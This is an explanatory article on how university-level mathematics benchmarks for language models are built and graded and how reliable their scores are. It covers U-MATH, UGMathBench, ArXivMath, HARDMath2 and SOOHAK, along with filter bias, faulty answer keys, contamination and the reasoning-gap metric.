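# University-Level Mathematics Benchmarks for Language Models: How They Are Built, What They Measure and How Reliable Their Scores Are

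## What is a university-level mathematics benchmark, and how is a score produced?

A university-level mathematics benchmark is a set of mathematics problems with rules for giving them to a large language model and grading its responses. The problems range from first-year calculus to the qualifying examinations that doctoral students take before they begin research. Some sets stay fixed after publication, while others gain new problems every month or quarter. The score is usually a single percentage. Companies quote these scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to rank models and track progress. The best known result on a benchmark at a given date is called the state of the art.

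A large language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one). It writes a solution by predicting one token after another. In *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey of about 120 studies, Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) point out that this training favours text that is plausible from one step to the next, which does not guarantee a valid derivation. Developers train the model further, but a fluent solution can still be wrong, so a person or a program has to mark it.

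### From problem to score

*U-MATH* (Chernyshev, Polshkov and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,100 problems from courses at US universities. In one, a particle moves along a horizontal line with position s(t) = 2t³ − 3t² − 12t + 8 at time t. The task is to find its velocity and acceleration functions, then the time intervals in which it speeds up or slows down.

The model receives this text followed by an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. The problem and instruction together form the prompt, and the model's output is the response. The test settings are everything about a run except the model and the problems, including the prompt's wording, the length limit, the tools, the number of attempts and the marking method. Chernyshev and colleagues allowed one attempt of up to 4,096 tokens, or 32,768 for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

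A good response differentiates once to get the velocity, v(t) = 6t² − 6t − 12 = 6(t − 2)(t + 1), and again to get the acceleration, a(t) = 12t − 6. The particle speeds up when the two have the same sign and slows down when the signs differ. Velocity changes sign at t = −1 and t = 2, and acceleration changes sign at t = 1/2, so these three times divide the time axis into four intervals.

| Interval | v(t) | a(t) | Particle |
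|---|---|---|---|
| t < −1 | positive | negative | slows down |
| −1 < t < 1/2 | negative | negative | speeds up |
| 1/2 < t < 2 | negative | positive | slows down |
| t > 2 | positive | positive | speeds up |

Marking the response requires a reference answer, which is stored with the problem. Here it gives the two functions, the intervals for speeding up, (0, 1/2) and (2, ∞), and the interval for slowing down, (1/2, 2). It leaves out all times before zero.

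Chernyshev and colleagues use an LLM judge, a language model that marks the answers. They give it the problem, the reference answer and the whole response, and tell it to extract the answer from the response, do any algebra needed to compare it with the reference answer, and finish with a yes or a no. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, instead used a symbolic checker, a program that tests algebraically whether two expressions are equal, so that 1/√3 and √3/3 count as the same answer. Either method can accept a wrong answer (false acceptance) or reject a right one (false rejection), and even the best judges that Chernyshev and colleagues tested did both.

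A model that reports all four intervals in the table has differentiated correctly, found the right sign changes and drawn the right conclusion on each interval. Under U-MATH's rules it should still get no credit, even for the two correct functions, because a problem counts as solved only if every part of the answer is right and complete.

That mark depends partly on calculus and partly on a convention that the problem does not state. The reference answer assumes that time starts at zero, but the problem as written puts no restriction on t. Chernyshev and colleagues mention that students commonly make the same slip, and a teacher who has told a class about the convention can reasonably fail it, but the model had not been told. Even a perfectly accurate judge would not help, because it would still compare the response with the reference answer.

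The last step is to calculate accuracy, which is the number of problems marked right divided by the total number of problems. The particle problem is worth about 0.09 of a percentage point on the whole of U-MATH, and two thirds of a point on the 150 text-only problems in differential calculus. The best model on those 150, OpenAI's o3-mini of January 2025, scored 88.0%, which means 18 problems were marked wrong. The percentage doesn't show how many of the 18 were marked wrong because of the calculus and how many because of something like the sign of t. To find out what o3-mini could not do in differential calculus, a reader would have to look at those 18 problems.

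### What counts as university level

"University-level" has no standard definition, and researchers who count the same questions get different totals. One example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues assembled from practice examinations and course material (*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, 2020). Chernyshev and colleagues put the university-level share of MMLU's mathematics questions at zero, while *UGMathBench* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts 116 college-level questions. The two groups also disagree on how many mathematics questions MMLU has, with Chernyshev and colleagues giving about 1,300 and *UGMathBench* giving 844. Another breakdown, in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2025), has 100 questions under College Mathematics and 100 more under Abstract Algebra.

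Some of this is a matter of wording, because Chernyshev and colleagues treat "college" and "university" as separate levels and file MMLU under college. Hendrycks and colleagues likened their college questions to the GRE subject test in mathematics, which students in the US take when they apply to graduate school, so counting none of them as university-level seems harsh.

The term "university-level" is also loose among the benchmarks that use it. Algebra and precalculus supply 300 of U-MATH's 900 text-only problems, although the academics who reviewed the set judged only 4.3% of it to be high-school material. Xu and colleagues took their 5,062 problems from a university's homework system, and 1,083 of them are arithmetic, algebra or trigonometry. Universities do teach these subjects, so the label is defensible, but including them changes what the average score means. GPT-4o, a 2024 model,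 scored 53.9% on U-MATH's text problems, with 90.0% in algebra and 80.0% in precalculus. Without those two subjects, its average over the remaining four is 38.3%. The choice of syllabus therefore changes the score by more than 15 points, which bears on the benchmark's construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure.

The level above coursework consists of proofs from the later undergraduate and early graduate years. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) contains 272 such problems in ten fields, from differential equations to graph theory, compiled using graduate textbooks and qualifying examinations. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two levels, with 200 undergraduate problems and 45 at the standard of a qualifying examination. One of the 45, which uses terms most calculus students will never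 have met, requires a proof that a smooth harmonic function which defines a tempered distribution must be a polynomial.

A model's success at one level is a poor predictor of its success at the next. Every model that Kong and colleagues tested did worse on the harder problems. The leader, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, fell from 64.5 to 48.9. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 46.5 to 17.8, behind several openly available models that it had beaten or nearly matched on the undergraduate set. With only 45 problems, the exact ranking is not very reliable, but Gemini's drop of nearly 29 points is hard to explain by bad luck on a few questions.

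Some benchmarks test research mathematics, which is beyond university level. *LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) takes lemmas (intermediate results on the way to a theorem) from newly posted papers and rewrites them so that they make sense on their own. *TCS-BENCH* (2026) does much the same for theoretical computer science, with 300 proof tasks.

### Answers, proofs and formal proofs

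Benchmarks differ in their level and in what the model has to submit. What it has to submit matters at least as much for the score as the level does.

The basic unit is a final-answer problem, which is marked only on the end result, such as a number, an expression or an interval. Lewkowycz and colleagues count a solution as correct if its final answer matches the reference answer, whatever the quality of the reasoning before it. Multiple choice is the narrowest version, where the end result is a letter.

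The answer to a proof problem is a written argument. A marker must judge it as a whole rather than match it to a short string, because one theorem can have many valid proofs. Gonzalez and colleagues therefore told their graders to give full credit to any complete argument, even if it used a different method from the reference solution.

A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check each step. *FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) pairs each problem in English with a statement of it in Lean, and the model has to produce a Lean proof that the checker accepts. The problems come from qualifying examinations and standard textbooks, and in March 2026 the best model solved 33.5% of them. Formal checking avoids relying on a marker who might misjudge a proof, but someone still has to make sure that the Lean statement means the same as the English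 one.

The format of a benchmark can greatly affect its results. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Benchmarks*) run MathArena, a platform at ETH Zurich that continuously tests new models on mathematics from recent papers. They run each model inside its harness, the software that gives it tools and manages its attempts. On the final-answer questions of September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 91.5% and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 82.1%. The order reversed on that month's Lean problems, where Sol scored 35.8% and Opus 47.2%. The two sets contain different problems, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to format. Still, which model appears better at research mathematics depends on whether the models submit final answers or Lean proofs.

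### From multiple choice to research questions

Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice in 2020 because free text was hard to evaluate. They compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token and took the most probable letter as its answer, so the model did not have to write a solution. Random guessing scores 25% on such a test. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9% over all 57 subjects but did little better than guessing in those that required a lot of calculation.

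A year later, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) replaced multiple-choice questions with 12,500 high-school competition problems that required free-form answers. A program could put each answer into a standard form and compare it character by character with the correct one. In 2022, Lewkowycz and colleagues applied this method to university material with OCWCourses, a set of 272 problems from the course materials that MIT publishes online. The set also covered science courses such as solid-state chemistry and special relativity, and it left out proofs because no program could mark them. Their best model, Minerva, solved 17.6% of the problems with one attempt at each, and 30.8% when they took the most common answer among 64 attempts.

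By the end of 2024 the older sets were saturated, meaning that leading models scored too close to the maximum for the benchmarks to separate them. Xu and colleagues, for example, cite a score of 94.8% on MATH for OpenAI's o1. Concern was also growing about contamination, the presence of benchmark problems or their solutions in a model's training data. The dedicated university sets of 2024 and 2025 were a response to both. Chernyshev and colleagues used previously unpublished problems. Xu and colleagues used three randomised versions of each problem, with different numbers in each, and reported effective accuracy, the share of problems that a model solves in every version. The strongest model they tested, o1-mini of September 2024, averaged 68.0% over the versions but had an effective accuracy of 56.3%.

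In U-MATH's own results, o1 already scored 93.1% on the text problems, and Chernyshev and colleagues acknowledged that this part of the benchmark was approaching saturation.

Saturation is only part of the reason that work in 2026 has moved towards proofs and research questions. Kong and colleagues deliberately excluded true-or-false and fill-in-the-blank questions because a model can get those right by guessing. Gonzalez and colleagues object that models often reach correct final answers through shortcuts or invented premises, which a short-answer test cannot detect. Peyronnet and colleagues object that contest and textbook problems are only proxies for research. That objection is stronger now that mathematicians use models in their research.

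Benchmarks with harder material have not stayed difficult for long. Peyronnet and colleagues reported a best score of 40.8% on their lemmas in February 2026. By August, *TCS-BENCH* reported 68% for GPT-5.6-Pro and 71% for a system combining several models. Dekoninck and colleagues have retired all their competition benchmarks because of saturation and contamination. The top score on their research questions rose from a little under 20% to 80.6% in about a year. In August 2026 they changed how they select questions to favour open problems and conjectures that a recent paper had resolved.

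Benchmarks still use final answers despite all this because they require little money and human time. Dekoninck and colleagues spend about $100 on model calls and one day on human review for each monthly edition of MathArena's final-answer questions. Gonzalez and colleagues needed 48 experts and more than 1,000 hours to grade the proofs that five models wrote for 272 problems.

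## Where do the problems come from, and which mathematics do they cover?

A university-level benchmark needs problems that have trustworthy answers and that models have not already seen, and it is hard to get both. Generations of students and teachers have checked the exercises in standard textbooks, but those exercises are all over the web. Models are unlikely to have seen a newly written problem, but perhaps only its author has ever solved it. The problems also have to be hard enough that the best models don't all get full marks, and how builders ensure this can change the scores a good deal.

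### Problems from university courses

Chernyshev and colleagues built U-MATH with Gradarius, a company that supplies mathematics software and teaching content to US universities. Gradarius had tens of thousands of problems used in current courses, with solutions by subject experts, and had not published them elsewhere.

To test reasoning rather than arithmetic, the team first dropped multiple-choice problems, problems marked as needing a calculator, and problems whose stored solution was shorter than 100 characters. Of the problems with pictures, they kept only those with a single image. They then ran five small open models (Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Mistral 7B, Mathstral 7B and NuminaMath 7B) on what remained and, in each of six subjects, kept the 150 text problems that these models solved least often on average. In-house mathematicians and Gradarius staff checked the selected problems for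 faulty statements and wrong answers. Finally, academics who teach calculus at the Stevens Institute of Technology judged whether the problems suited a university course. The figure of 4.3% at high-school level comes from their judgements.

Running five small models costs little, but this method also requires a partner with a large private stock of problems, and most research groups don't have one. Because the problems come from that stock, the benchmark can only cover what the partner's customers teach.

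The equal quotas also make some subjects easier than others, because the 150 problems chosen for each subject are only the hardest that Gradarius had in that subject. Llama-3.1 8B, one of the five filter models, still solved 60.0% of the text problems in algebra, compared with 17.3% in differential calculus.

Xu and colleagues instead started from homework at their university, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, which sets exercises through WeBWorK, an open-source platform that many universities use. Each WeBWorK problem is a short program that fills in the numbers at random, so that students get different versions and can't copy each other's answers. The program also restricts the numbers so that every version needs the same method. In one example, an exponent always equals 2a − 1, where a is another number in the problem.

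To turn the homework into a benchmark, Xu and colleagues removed problems that had images or lacked random versions. They converted the web pages to LaTeX and checked the results against the originals by hand. They then deleted near-duplicates within each subject and labelled every problem by answer type. The programs also supplied the three versions of each problem needed to calculate effective accuracy.

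UGMathBench did not select problems for difficulty, so it is closer than U-MATH to what a student meets in an ordinary week. The homework system also recorded how students did, which is rare. On 100 randomly chosen problems, each attempted by between 99 and 1,537 students, 56.5% of first attempts were right, and 96.1% were right by the last attempt. The model o1-mini averaged 68.0%, somewhat above students' first attempts and well below what they reached with feedback, though the comparison is rough because the model's average covers the whole set.

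The university already had the problems, so most of the work was converting and checking them. After that, a new version takes almost no effort, because the program only needs a new random seed. This method favours mathematics that a program can both vary and mark. It is easy to change the coefficients in an integral, but there is no similar way to produce fifty versions of a proof that every compact metric space is complete.

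Some problems are also harder to understand outside the website. Xu and colleagues found some with long tables and some that used a variable defined in an earlier exercise. A student can scroll up to find the definition, but the model never receives it.

### Questions from new papers

Dekoninck and colleagues can draw on new papers every month for ArXivMath, the final-answer part of MathArena, whereas course problems are new only once. ArXivMath tests research mathematics, but its construction method is well documented and could in principle work with any steady supply of new material.

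Since August 2026, each edition has gone through four stages, and in the first three OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does the work:

1. The model reads the abstracts of recent papers and looks for results that could become a question. This removes about 95% of the papers at little cost.
2. For each remaining paper, the model reads the full text and extracts one question, its answer and the passages that support the answer. It can still reject the paper at this point.
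3. In a separate pass, the model checks that the passages support the answer, that the answer is unique and new, and that the question makes sense without the paper and doesn't give the answer away.
4. A person reviews what is left and makes corrections.

Of the 57 questions in the August edition, 25 come from papers that settled an open problem. One question concerns harmonic functions on a ball of radius 1 that are not identically zero. It asks how large an area of the ball's surface can consist of points where such a function and its gradient are both zero.

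The earlier method drew its candidates only from abstracts and produced about 200 a month, of which about 30 survived its filters. Abstracts may leave out assumptions that a theorem needs, so a model checked the paper for them and added them. Another filter addressed questions that could be answered by guessing from older results, which can happen even when the paper is new. Dekoninck and colleagues also had a model check that the paper's authors had published in the field before, because a newcomer's paper is more likely to contain a mistake.

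Creating an edition takes $100 in model calls, or less than $2 for each of August's questions, plus a day of the reviewer's time. Even so, there was no July 2026 edition, because the team lacked the money to create it and run the models on it. Running the models can easily cost more than creating the questions. Gemini 4 Argon, the most expensive of the leading models, costs an average of $11.49 per problem on MathArena's current benchmarks, so running it once on 57 questions would cost more than $600.

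The method favours results that can be reduced to one checkable answer, such as a constant or a maximum, but much of mathematics has no such answer. Peyronnet and colleagues ask for proofs of lemmas, which don't need a final answer, and get hundreds of problems from one week of papers, whereas final-answer benchmarks get tens from a month.

A second possible bias is that GPT-6 Astra, the language model that picks and words the questions, may choose ones that suit it and related models. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, currently leads the ranking. Dekoninck and colleagues doubt that this bias matters much. Across 28 models, ArXivMath scores have a correlation of 0.95 with scores on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a research-level set written by human experts. This is good evidence that ArXivMath ranks models sensibly overall, but weaker evidence against a small bias toward OpenAI models,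 because the 28 models probably differ so much in strength that a few extra points for one company's models would hardly lower the correlation.

Peyronnet and colleagues show the risk of skipping human review. They used language models to decide whether each extracted lemma was self-contained, then had mathematicians check a sample of the approved ones. The mathematicians agreed that 75.5% to 96.5% of these were self-contained, depending on the models and the extraction method. In the worst case, about one approved lemma in four still depended on something elsewhere in the paper.

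### Problems written to defeat a model

People can also write new problems and test them on a model as they go. Roggeveen, Wang and colleagues built *HARDMath2* this way in a graduate course in applied mathematics at Harvard. Every week, each student had to write at least one original problem that Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model from around the start of 2025, could not solve. The students worked in a shared spreadsheet with a button that sent a problem to a model and marked the reply. Every problem needed a solution and a numerical check of that solution, and other students then verified it. The final oral exam included a question about a problem the student had submitted, which discouraged students from submitting problems they did not understand.

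The benchmark has 211 problems, some adapted from textbooks. Most require an approximate formula where there is no convenient exact solution. In a boundary-layer problem, for instance, the solution of a differential equation changes very quickly in a thin region near one end. The student has to find one approximation for that region and another for the rest, then join the two.

The students soon learned ways to make models fail, such as disguising a familiar equation. The Fisher–KPP equation, which can describe a population spreading through space, has well-known travelling-wave solutions. If an extra term makes the whole population drift, the original equation still holds for an observer moving with the drift. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not use this fact. It chose the wave speed so that an inconvenient term would cancel, although the equation fixes that speed, and got the wrong answer. Another trick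 was to add a complicated term that equals zero at the intended solution. Models that could often solve the plain equation then searched for a different kind of solution.

These tricks make problems harder, but they also change what the benchmark measures. Recognizing the moving frame is a real skill in applied mathematics. A term designed to vanish is more of a trap, and would be unusual in an equation from physics or biology. A low score on HARDMath2 therefore reflects some mixture of weak asymptotic methods and susceptibility to traps.

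Students wrote the Harvard problems as coursework and learned something by doing so. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) paid contributors for the problems in *SOOHAK*. The South Korean government supported the project with about $550,000, and most contributors could earn between $36 and $3,623 for each accepted problem. SOOHAK and its easier companion, SOOHAK-Mini, contain 1,141 problems in total, so the funding comes to about $480 per problem. That figure also covers translation, review and testing, but the scale of funding is still very different from ArXivMath's.

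Each submitted problem went through a series of stages, and it passed a stage only if the models used there failed to solve it. The first stage used small open models such as Qwen3-8B, and the second used medium-sized ones such as Qwen3-32B. Problems that got no further than these stages went into SOOHAK-Mini. A problem could enter the main Challenge set only if all the large open models on the panel, including gpt-oss-120B, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, failed to solve it.

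Contributors adapted to this by building problems from specialised research papers, which was a safer way to earn the higher fee than writing original contest-style problems. Those took a long time to write and often failed to reach the Challenge set. Contributors also found it easier to defeat models when the relevant mathematics was scattered across obscure sources or behind a paywall. This pushes the benchmark towards obscure knowledge rather than difficult reasoning. The shift is not complete, however, as a language model that sorted the problems by style and background labelled 69 of the 340 Challenge problems as undergraduate.

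### What happens when model failure decides

U-MATH, HARDMath2 and SOOHAK all use model failure to choose problems, which affects scores for reasons unrelated to mathematical ability. Suppose models A and B each solve 600 of 1,000 problems, and a builder keeps the 400 that A failed. If A gives the same answers again, it scores 0% on the new benchmark. B's score depends on how much its failures overlap with A's. If they are independent, B will solve about 60% of the 400 and score about 60 points above A, though the two did equally well on the original problems. If B is similar to A and fails the same problems, it will also score 0%.

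A filter model rarely scores exactly zero, because its answers vary between attempts and it later solves some of the problems it failed during filtering. U-MATH also reduces the effect by averaging over five models from different families. Llama-3.1 8B, one of the five, scored 33.7% on the text problems it had helped to select, while Ministral 8B, a model of the same size that was not one of the five, scored 26.9%.

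The effect is harder to dismiss in HARDMath2, where Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 8.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking scored 60.1%. Roggeveen and colleagues describe this as a marked improvement between generations. Some of it surely is, but the students chose their problems because the older model failed on them. The other models' scores suggest that this selection also lowered the scores of similar models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which like Gemini 2.0 Flash answer without long working, scored even lower, at 4.2% and 7.4%. The o-series and Gemini 2.5 models, which reason at length, all scored between 45% and about 60%. Some gap was expected because reasoning models are better at mathematics in general. Selecting problems that a non-reasoning model failed has probably widened it, but the published scores aren't enough to work out by how much.

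SOOHAK offers a better test because it used the large open models to filter problems for its Challenge set but not for SOOHAK-Mini. On SOOHAK-Mini, Qwen3-235B scored 56.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51.4%. On the Challenge set, which included only problems that Qwen3-235B had failed, the order reversed, with 8.0% for Qwen and 10.4% for Opus. gpt-oss-120B's lead over Opus also shrank, from nearly 10 points to less than one. We would expect these changes if filtering lowered the scores of the models used for it, but the Challenge set also contains more advanced mathematics, which may suit Opus better.

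The gates may help explain a gap the paper reports between open and closed models. Son and colleagues found that the best open model, Kimi-2.5, was only 6 points behind GPT-5 on SOOHAK-Mini but scored 13.9% against GPT-5's 26.4% on the Challenge set. They take this as a sign that open models do less well on unpublished mathematics close to research. However, every model they name in the gates is open. Kimi-2.5 is not among them, so its drop may reflect a real weakness. It may also be similar enough to the gate models that it tends to fail on the same problems. Separating the two explanations would require running the same models on problems of the same level that were either unfiltered or filtered with closed models.

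The gates also have less influence than the description suggests, because 112 of the 340 Challenge problems were bought separately. At least one model had already solved each of those 112 problems.

Selecting problems that models fail also selects faulty problems. If the reference answer is wrong, or the statement lacks something essential, models will nearly always be marked wrong, and the problem will pass the filter as a hard one. For UGMathBench, Xu and colleagues took 100 problems on which o1-mini had failed at least one of the three versions, examined all 300 versions, and found 19 (6.3%) to be faulty. Problems that o1-mini failed in at least one version make up 43.7% of the benchmark, and they estimate that about 2.7% of the full set is faulty. A benchmark made only of such problems would therefore have more than twice the fault rate of the full set. The estimate rests on a small number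 of problems, since a fault in one version probably affects the other two.

The problem gets worse as the filter model gets better. Suppose 27 of 1,000 problems are faulty and no model ever gets a faulty one right. A filter model that solves half of the 973 sound problems leaves about 487 of them and all 27 faulty ones, so about 5% of the new benchmark is faulty. A filter model that solves 95% of the sound problems leaves only about 49 of them, so more than a third of the benchmark is faulty. Today's best models solve nearly all ordinary calculus problems, so a benchmark made of the calculus problems they fail will probably have many mistakes in its answer key.

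A sample problem in the appendix of *HARDMath2* shows how small such a mistake can be. It asks for an approximate solution of εy″ − xy + x³y = 0, where ε is very small. The worked solution treats the second term as −xy′, so the printed equation is missing a prime. The stored answer is correct only for the intended equation, and a model that correctly solved the printed one would get no credit. The error may be in the paper but not the dataset, but a filter could not tell a problem with such an error from a difficult one.

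Human checking can remove many of these faults, but choosing problems that models fail also makes the checking harder. Son and colleagues treat it as a good sign when a model independently reaches the contributor's answer. That sign is missing for any problem chosen because every model on the panel failed it. When the answers disagreed, the team asked the contributor to solve the problem again, and they corrected 87 submissions this way. They also made a separate test from 99 of the ill-posed problems they rejected, in which a model has to point out what is wrong with the question. The purchased problems were easier to check because at least one model solution was always available to compare with the contributor's.

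Chernyshev and colleagues were right to have experts look for errors after the models had selected the problems, since by then the faulty ones were concentrated in a smaller set.

### Which subjects are in the sets

The five benchmarks cover quite different mathematics.

| Benchmark | Problems | Subjects | Answers | With images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-MATH | 1,100 | Algebra, precalculus, differential, integral and multivariable calculus, sequences and series | Free-form, often in several parts | 18% |
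| UGMathBench | 5,062, in three versions each | 16 subjects, from arithmetic to abstract algebra | Ten types, including numbers, expressions, intervals, multiple choice and lists | None |
| ArXivMath | 387, of which 157 are in current use | Topics of recent research papers | One exact answer | None |
| HARDMath2 | 211 | Differential equations, integrals and series, mostly by approximation | One formula | None |
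| SOOHAK with SOOHAK-Mini | 1,141 | Mainly number theory, algebra, combinatorics, analysis and geometry | One final answer, or a diagnosis for the 99 ill-posed problems | None |

The UGMathBench paper gives the benchmark's size as 5,062 problems in the abstract and main text, but as 5,562 in a table of statistics. The larger number is probably a typing error, since the smaller one appears more often.

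U-MATH is essentially a calculus benchmark with preparatory material. Its "algebra" section covers equations, polynomials and the slopes of lines, not the abstract algebra of groups and rings that mathematics students take later. It has no section for linear algebra, probability, differential equations or analysis. A few topics also make up a large share of their subjects. Integration by substitution accounts for 83 of the 208 problems in integral calculus, and Taylor, Maclaurin and Fourier series account for 88 of the 154 in sequences and series. A model that is unusually good or bad at substitution will therefore get a misleading integral calculus score. Chernyshev and colleagues acknowledge that the set does not cover the full range of advanced subjects, and suggest extending it to subjects such as complex analysis.

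U-MATH is the only one of the five benchmarks with images, but some of its image problems can be solved without the image. Models that could not process images received only the text of these problems. One of these models, o1-mini, still had 46.5% of its answers marked correct, more than GPT-4o with the images (33.5%). Chernyshev and colleagues point to guessing, marking errors and problems solvable from the text alone. A score on this part of U-MATH therefore doesn't measure only how well a model reads graphs.

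UGMathBench is much broader, covering linear algebra, number theory, combinatorics, probability, statistics, differential equations, complex analysis, abstract algebra and financial mathematics. But more than half of it (2,719 problems) is arithmetic, algebra, trigonometry or calculus, and Xu and colleagues say some of the other subjects have few problems. The balance matters because the subjects differ greatly in difficulty. Averaged over the 23 models they tested, effective accuracy was 62.8% in arithmetic and below 10% in abstract algebra, differential equations and financial mathematics. The overall score mostly reflects the large subjects, so a model could improve a lot in abstract algebra with little change in its overall score.

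Even the scores by subject need some care. The paper's list of topics puts vector fields under single-variable calculus, and limits and techniques of integration under multivariable calculus, so the two lists appear to be swapped. If the problems are mislabelled in the same way, the two calculus scores are swapped too.

SOOHAK, by contrast, takes 400 of its 1,141 problems from number theory and combinatorics, and has only three on ordinary differential equations and one on statistics. Number theory is a convenient source of the problems the project paid for, which are hard and have short, unique answers. An engineering student choosing a model to help with coursework would learn more from UGMathBench, despite its age.

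Neither of the two coursework sets, U-MATH and UGMathBench, has a section for real analysis or topology, which are central to a mathematics degree. Students in those courses mostly write proofs, which neither set can mark. Evidence about that part of the degree has to come from proof benchmarks such as QEDBENCH and AdvancedMathBench.

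## Does a high score show mathematical ability or familiarity with the problems?

A model that scores 90% on a calculus benchmark may be good at calculus, or it may have been trained on the problems. This is a question of construct validity, which is how well a score reflects the ability people take it to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers also test things they can't observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists several things to look for. A test has content validity if its tasks cover all the important parts of the ability. It has convergent validity if its scores agree with those on other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they agree less well with tests of something else. U-MATH has no real analysis or topology, so it has poor content validity as a test of a whole mathematics degree, though it could still be a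 good test of calculus.

Contamination can make a score misleading even when the problems cover the right material. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. In test-data contamination, the training data contain the benchmark's problems or near-copies of them, so the model can answer from memory. In task contamination, the training data contain many problems of the same type. A model that has seen three word problems may have to reason through a fourth, but after 10,000 it may only need to complete a familiar pattern.

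Test-data contamination plainly inflates a score, but it is less clear that task contamination does. A student who has practised a thousand integrals and can now solve any that yields to substitution has learned substitution, and we wouldn't call that cheating. Task contamination becomes a problem only when people treat the score as evidence of something broader, such as the ability to find a method the model has never practised.

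Public problem sets end up in training data. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives contamination scores for MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, in four small open models. The scores range from 26.3% for Gemma-2-2B to 70.8% for Falcon3-3B-Instruct, compared with about 14.8% for the comparison model, Pythia-1.4B. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, a minimal change to the text reduced the score to zero for every model. Because these are small models and school-level problems, the figures don't show how far the leading models have memorised university sets, but they make it hard to assume that a popular public benchmark has stayed out of the training data.

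### Keeping the problems new

The simplest defence is to keep the problems secret. Son and colleagues let only two reviewers see a SOOHAK submission before its author agreed to include it, and told contributors not to paste their questions into public chatbots. They planned to publish the problems in late 2026 and to test models themselves on request until then. But outsiders can't check a private set's answer key for mistakes or find out why a model failed. Xu and colleagues published UGMathBench's answers partly for this reason. Secrecy is also incomplete, because testing a closed model through its developer's service sends the developer the questions.

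Rewording allows a benchmark to use textbook problems and stay public. Gonzalez and colleagues rephrased every problem in QEDBENCH by hand, so memorising the original wording alone should not help a model. But the proof stays the same, so a model that recognises the theorem can still recall the textbook's argument.

Reworded copies can also get into the training data, where they are harder to find than exact ones. A common test for contamination is whether a model assigns unusually high probability to a problem's text. *DVD* (2026) includes a test case in which a problem keeps its mathematics but has new names, numbers and setting. Methods based on predictability did poorly on it because changing a few words was enough to alter the probabilities they rely on. A developer who removes only exact copies from the training data may therefore leave many reworded ones behind.

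Dekoninck and colleagues release a new edition of ArXivMath every month and retire each one after three months. They run the models without internet access because the answers are in public papers. They report that a model nearly always does about as well on editions that came out after its release as on earlier ones. If models had memorised the older questions, we would expect them to score lower on the newer ones.

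This check can detect only large effects because each edition has about 50 questions. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model, scored 64.2% on the September 2026 questions and 45.7% on October's, while the other four models in the main results table fell by between 1 and 7 points. Leakage could explain Kimi's drop, but so could bad luck or a set of questions that suited it less well.

Renewal also doesn't prevent task contamination. Dekoninck and colleagues ran their question-making method on older papers and got almost 6,000 training questions. They had a larger model answer these and trained Qwen3.5-2B, a very small model, on the answers. It gained 2.8 points on ArXivMath and 10.6 points on a true-or-false version of BrokenArXiv, a benchmark of false statements, without seeing any of the test questions. It may have learned some mathematics or just got used to this kind of question, and we can't tell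 which from the scores.

### What the reasoning gap measures

Randomised versions of a problem are meant to expose memorisation, because a model that has memorised the answer to one version should fail when the numbers change. Xu and colleagues therefore compare a model's average accuracy across the three versions of each problem in UGMathBench with its effective accuracy, which counts only the problems it solves in all three. They call the difference the reasoning gap.

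For o1-mini, which scored highest of the 23 models tested from 2024 or earlier, the gap was 11.7 points (68.0% against 56.3%). Xu and colleagues argue that a model that solves a problem by proper reasoning should solve every version of it. They therefore treat effective accuracy as a measure of "true reasoning" and a gap of zero as ideal.

The argument leaves out ordinary slips. Here are three imaginary models with the same average accuracy:

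| Imaginary model | Average accuracy | Effective accuracy | Reasoning gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an independent 80% chance of solving each version | 80% | 51.2% | 28.8 points |
| Always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Always solves 70% of the problems and has memorised the first version of all the others | 80% | 70% | 10 points |

The model in the top row has memorised nothing, yet it has by far the largest gap. It can use a correct method for every problem but makes a mistake one time in five, so it gets all three versions right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%. The only model that has memorised anything has a gap of 10 points, and its gap would be zero if it had memorised all three versions. A reasoning gap can therefore come from occasional mistakes as well as dependence on particular numbers, and a small gap doesn't rule out memorisation.

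Xu and colleagues examined 100 problems on which o1-mini had failed at least one version, and it had failed all three versions of 56 of them. If the same proportion holds across the whole benchmark, o1-mini solved every version of about 56% of the problems, no version of about 25%, and some but not all versions of the remaining 19%. That last group accounts for the entire 11.7-point gap. Calculation errors were the most common mistake in the sample, which suggests that the gap came from slips.

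Results also vary considerably when the numbers stay the same. Son and colleagues gave each model three attempts at every SOOHAK problem, with identical wording. On SOOHAK-Mini, GPT-5 was right in 72.2% of its attempts but solved 81.5% of the problems at least once. This gap means its results changed between attempts on at least 14% of the problems. That is a different model on different problems, but it suggests that much of o1-mini's 19% could be ordinary variation. One could test this by comparing a model's results on three attempts at one version of each problem with its results on one attempt at each of three versions. If the results varied equally in both cases, changing the numbers would not explain the variation.

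Xu and colleagues tested whether contamination widens the gap. They mixed some of the problems from one version into other training material and trained Llama-3-8B on the result. The gap grew from 3.43 points when they included 5% of the test problems to 4.64 when they included 20%, an increase of only about a point. They don't report the gap for the same training without any test problems. The ordinary instruction-trained Llama-3-8B had a gap of 7.64 points, larger than that of any deliberately contaminated model, so comparing gaps between models is a poor way to find out which of them has seen the test.

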